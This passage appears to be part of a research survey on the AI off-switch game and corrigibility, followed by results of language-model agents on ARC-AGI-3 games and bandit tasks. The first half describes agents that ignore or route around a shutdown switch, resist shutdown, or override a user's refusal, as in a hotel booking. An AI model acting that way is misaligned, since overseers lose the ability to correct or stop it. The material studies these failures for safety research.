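Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the person can correct the robot if the robot treats each of the person's moves as a deliberate message. Someone who wanted B could have made this clear by placing a block on top, so the robot can infer A from a block placed at the side. In their example, the person can then convey either goal, whatever the robot believed at first. But the robot's list of possible goals must still include the right one.

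*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which no amount of learning helps. An agent can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the agent calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty agent expects the risky action to bring either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human orders and however much it learns about θ. In 5 percent of cases, the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average result by 2.5. No case brings more than 2, so the human can't expect a positive result under any strategy.

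Carey then adds an off switch that the human can use after the risky action has begun but before it does any harm. A faulty agent ignores the switch because it expects a higher payoff from continuing. Programming the agent to obey every shutdown order solves the problem at first. The human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, for a payoff of 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if another route leads to the same result and the switch doesn't work on it, the faulty agent takes that route.

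Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't reliably help either. If the reward is large, even a working agent shuts down and accomplishes nothing. If the reward equals what the agent would have gained by continuing, it works when avoiding the switch carries a small penalty, but fails when avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit.

Carey explains that the earlier theorems don't cover these cases because they assume the agent's posterior is correct. An off switch is meant for when other precautions have failed, and a mistake in the agent's prior or reward function is one of the more likely failures. Carey's numbers are invented, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

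### Newer versions of the game

Several works from 2025 drop other assumptions of the original game. Neth questions whether the agent will value learning. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence, provided it maximises expected reward and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Designers may want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but such an agent sometimes prefers to avoid evidence because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating also takes too much computation in large problems, so a realistic agent should allow for errors in its own updates. Neth shows that any such doubt can make it rational to refuse free evidence in some situations.

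Even an agent that always values learning may not defer to the user. Suppose the assistant is 90 percent sure the user will like the hotel, as in the second hotel example, and that she gives the wrong answer 2 percent of the time. If she says no, there is still a 16 percent chance she would like it. She would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so the assistant expects booking to be worth about 2.8 despite her refusal. It is therefore willing to hear her answer but books the hotel either way.

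Neth accepts that this is reasonable if the agent's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want. If the agent's deference depends on its prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. In their example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code works on only one of them. The user knows the version but can't see which kind of code it is, while the assistant sees the code but doesn't know the version. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

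| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best rule is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 immediately and asks only about code for version 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant then bypasses the switch in half the cases, even though the user makes no mistakes and both want the same thing.

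Giving the overseer some additional information can make the agent defer less, although Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the user knows only the first digit. When she knows the full version number, the assistant does best by asking about only one of the two kinds of code. The average result rises from 1 to 1.33 because her better information lets them divide the decisions more efficiently. Limited communication between them can also reduce deference.

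The user is better off in these cases as measured by the game's payoffs. Garber and colleagues are still concerned, because those payoffs may leave out some of what she wants. Their model also keeps the assumption that the agent loses nothing by asking.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the agent learn about U from the human instead of assuming that its beliefs are given. The human sends the agent comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better, and may choose the worse recipe by mistake. The agent uses these comparisons to decide whether to act, stop or defer. In 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each, an agent that kept only a single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred. They prove that when the human can make mistakes, an agent defers only if it is uncertain. The same is true for a human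 who makes no mistakes when messages have a cost. They therefore advise against building agents on learning methods that don't measure their own uncertainty. Their proofs assume that the agent and the human share the same prior, which they consider unlikely in practice.

### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

Other researchers try to make deference last after the agent has learned what it can. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent five separate goals in a strict ranking. Deference, keeping the switch accessible, honesty and low impact all rank above the task, so no gain on the task can justify disabling the switch. The guarantee is exact for a single round of the off-switch game. For longer tasks in which the agent learns its goals imperfectly, the paper gives an upper limit on the probability that the agent violates a safety goal.

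In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent learns from rewards when to ask and when to act alone. It defers because of how people reward it, not because it is uncertain about what they want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires the agent's preferences about obeying a shutdown order to be independent of its preferences about the task.

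With a separate goal of this kind, an agent can be confident about its task and still leave the switch alone. Designers then need to get only the deference goal right, rather than everything people value. Carey had recommended a similar approach, in which obedience to shutdown orders depends on one small module that people can check. But the agent must recognise every way of bypassing the switch as a violation, including ways its designers didn't think of. Permanent deference also has a drawback when the overseer makes mistakes, since an agent that always obeys can't do better than its orders.

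## Language-model agents in unfamiliar games and choice tests

An agent's reason to leave its off switch alone weakens as it learns, so it matters how quickly present systems learn. The earlier bounds don't establish this, because many of them describe the hardest environment in a class or a method that nobody can run. For language models, researchers can measure it directly by counting a model's moves in a game that nobody has explained to it, or by having it choose repeatedly among a few options with unknown rewards. By late 2026, the best models learned such games in fewer moves than a typical person, but some smaller models could still fail to find the best of three options because of that option's name.

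### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games, in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. In its prompt, a model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win. Finishing a level leads to the next one, which usually combines rules from earlier levels.

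The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. To keep players from winning by luck, they aimed for random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, except on some opening levels.

For each level, the score compares the number of actions the agent used, a, with a human baseline, h:

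level score = (h/a)².

An agent scores 100 percent on a level if it uses as many actions as the baseline, 25 percent if it uses twice as many, and 1 percent if it uses ten times as many, because the score squares the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions. Without squaring, an agent that used twice as many actions would score 50 percent, which the designers thought too generous. A level score can't exceed 115 percent, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15, so an agent that never finishes the last level scores at most 10/15. Only moves in the game count as actions, however long the agent thinks between them.

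An agent that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using twice as many actions as the baseline, would score 1.7 percent. A score below 1 percent therefore means the agent learned very little even about the opening levels.

The human baseline, h, was originally the action count of the second-best human player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge determined whether they could still finish in the minimum number of actions. A lucky player could then set a standard that good reasoning couldn't match, so ARC Prize now uses the median action count among players who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of finishers is even. Suppose five people finish a level in 18, 20, 22, 24 and 30 actions. An agent that takes 24 would have scored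 69 percent under the old rule and scores 84 percent under the new one. ARC Prize also raised the cap on level scores from 100 to 115 percent. Together, the two changes increased scores by only about half a percentage point.

The foundation describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. But on the 25 public games, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. In one of these games, only two of 14 players reached the end, so the slower player's result is the baseline for the last level.

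### From below 1 percent to 100 percent

In March 2026, the best of four leading models on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize later studied 160 runs by two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1 percent. According to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the models usually noticed what a key did but failed to work out what it was for. They also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing the wrong rules. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

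Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent. The table gives later models' scores, which come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The two OpenAI models and Gemini got their best scores in a setup that also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves.

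| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 percent | 97.5 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 percent | 97.7 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 percent | 100 percent |

In the standard setup, scores rose from 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra, a very large increase for two months. News reports often compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9 percent came from a different setup.

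The action counts are more informative than scores so close to the maximum. OpenAI's models have a setting for how much they reason before each move. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent at "high" and 98.6 percent at "max" with its reasoning kept. In the "max" run, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who finished the level, so on later levels the model was compared with players who had solved all the earlier ones. ARC Prize had expected that an AI system able to solve these games might still need much more exploration than a person, but it found that leading models are about as efficient as people once they understand the rules.

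### What the agent remembers

The gap between the two setups comes mostly from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in the standard setup, the software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 40 frames fit within that limit.

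OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent. For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. It scored 96.7 percent at the lowest reasoning setting when its reasoning was kept, compared with 62.7 percent at the highest setting in the standard setup.

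The theory in the earlier cases assumes that agents never forget a result or lose their posterior. An agent that does forget needs more feedback than the bounds suggest, because it has to relearn some things.

Better use of the record can also help a model that plays badly by itself. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan their moves. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent on the public games. When a game's score was below 80 percent, Zeng and colleagues reran it with the model at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, so the score doesn't count actions in the discarded runs.

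Help designed for particular games may not work in others. When Claude Opus 4.6 used software that researchers had built around three public games, its score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of a fourth game but stayed at 0 on a fifth.

### Why the lower bounds still hold

In one of these games, the human baseline is fewer than five actions on the first level and about 50 on the sixth. The general bound for a problem with the corridor's dimensions was 80,000 episodes. That bound is much larger because most of the episodes go into averaging out chance, and nothing in ARC-AGI-3 is random. If a key turns an object once, it will do so again in the same situation, so one press is enough to learn this.

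Each action also gives the player a lot of feedback. Suppose a game's rules take 2,000 bits to describe. If each action revealed only a yes or no, the player would need at least 2,000 actions in the worst case to identify the rules. But a frame of 4,096 cells in 16 colours can carry up to 16,384 bits. Although most of a new frame repeats the previous one, 20 frames could be enough if each provided 100 bits about the rules.

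An agent can use this information by discarding every set of rules that contradicts a frame, much like Sunehag and Hutter's agent for environments without randomness. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrols, plus one that checked its predictions against what happened.

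The agent also needs a good prior. The grid allows 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ frames, so no agent could learn about each one separately. If one click among 4,096 identical-looking cells won the game and the others revealed nothing, any agent would need about 2,048 clicks on average. A player who recognises three objects on the screen can start by clicking each of them. This works because the designers built the games around ideas that people already have, and models learn many of these ideas in training. An agent with a wrong prior wastes actions, as GPT-5.5 did when it mistook a game for Breakout.

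Some of this prior may come from practice on similar games. ARC Prize thinks this happened with two earlier versions of the test, which used static puzzles. In one run, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' usual colour code, although its prompt hadn't mentioned the code or the name of the test. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful. But the score counts only actions taken in the game, not the experience that built the prior.

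### How pre-training reduces the number of tries

Suppose the doors of the 20-position corridor carried hints that a language model could partly understand. If the model ignored the hints and chose at random, it would need about 3.1 million independent attempts for a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once. If the hints let it choose the right door 90 percent of the time, each attempt would succeed with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, and 24 attempts would be enough. At 99 percent per door, two attempts would be enough. A moderate improvement at each step therefore greatly reduces the number of attempts needed to complete a long series of steps.

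In the theory, a pre-trained model has high *coverage* if it already gives good answers a reasonable probability. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) distinguishes the number of answers a model has to generate from the number on which it needs feedback. The paper studies models in which the probability of an answer depends on a weighted sum of known features. If a method can use the pre-trained model only by drawing answers from it, poor coverage makes a long computation unavoidable. When good answers have a probability of one in a million, the method may have to draw about a million before it finds one. The amount of feedback doesn't have to grow in the same way. The paper's method, SpannerSampling, generates many answers but gets feedback only on a small selection whose features represent the rest.

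ARC-AGI-3 favours this division of labour because a model can consider and reject any number of plans before it moves. But the computation for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the set's 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### Choosing by the label

Bandit problems are much simpler than these games, and language models used to do badly at them. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems described in words. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when it was told to reason step by step and given a summary of each option's average reward so far. In the other tests, models often stopped trying the best option after a few poor results.

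Words can also mislead a model. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options with rewards of 75, 50 and 25 and changed only the names. These could be ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest"), words of praise or disgust, or descriptions such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". The best-sounding name went to the best option when the labels were meant to help and to the worst when they were meant to mislead. Random strings of letters and digits served as a control.

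Austin and colleagues measured regret as a share of what an agent would lose by always choosing the worst option, so choosing at random gives 0.50. They compared the models with UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that picks the option with the highest average reward plus a bonus for options it has rarely tried. UCB1 doesn't use the labels, and its regret was 0.15. The table shows results for a clothing recommendation task with no randomness in the rewards. The first number in each cell is for helpful labels and the second is for misleading ones.

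| Labels | OLMo-3.1 32B | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Descriptions | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| Praise or disgust | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

With misleading ranks, OLMo kept choosing the option called "Highest", which paid 25 each time, and never tried "Lowest", which paid 75. Trying each option once would have shown which paid more. OLMo failed in the same way as the earlier Bayesian agent that never tried option B. Relying on labels also let OLMo beat UCB1 when the labels were accurate, because UCB1 has to try the poor options before it can avoid them.

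The models also explored much more when the rewards were negative (−25, −50 and −75), even though the gaps between the options were unchanged. They seem to treat a positive number as good enough and a negative one as a reason to look elsewhere. Austin and colleagues found that warning the models that labels may mislead increased exploration slightly, while telling them to explore increased it a lot. Both prompts usually reduced regret when the labels were misleading and increased it when the labels were helpful.

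These results come from only ten runs per condition, and the three models are much weaker than those that finished the ARC-AGI-3 games. Misleading labels affected Gemini far less than the other two, so stronger models may resist them better. Even so, Gemini's regret reached 0.56 with misleading descriptions on a task that also required it to consider the user's tastes and climate. A developer who tests an agent only where names are accurate can't tell how much of the agent's success comes from learning rather than from the names.

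### Noise, irreversible actions and goals set by people

Neither test shows much about learning from noisy results. Austin and colleagues repeated their experiment with random variation, but even at the highest level of variation, one reward provided 2.0 units of evidence for telling an average of 75 from an average of 50. One patient in the comparison of two treatments provided about 0.020 units, a hundredth as much. Without prior knowledge about the treatments, a model that learns a game in half as many moves as a person would still need at least the number of patients set by the lower bound to compare them.

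Mistakes in the games also have few lasting consequences. Some games have an undo key, and human testers could restart a level whenever they liked. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that an agent that uses fewer actions is exposed to fewer hazards, which is true if every action is about equally risky. But an agent in Heaven or Hell takes only one action that matters, and it would do better to take extra steps to find a mentor. ARC-AGI-3 has no mentor and would count such steps against the agent.

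Finally, the games have fixed goals, which the player has to discover, and a game confirms each success by moving on to the next level. An assistant seldom gets such clear confirmation from its user. Even clear confirmation can mislead. Opus 4.7 finished a level with a false idea of how the game worked, and held on to that idea because it had succeeded.
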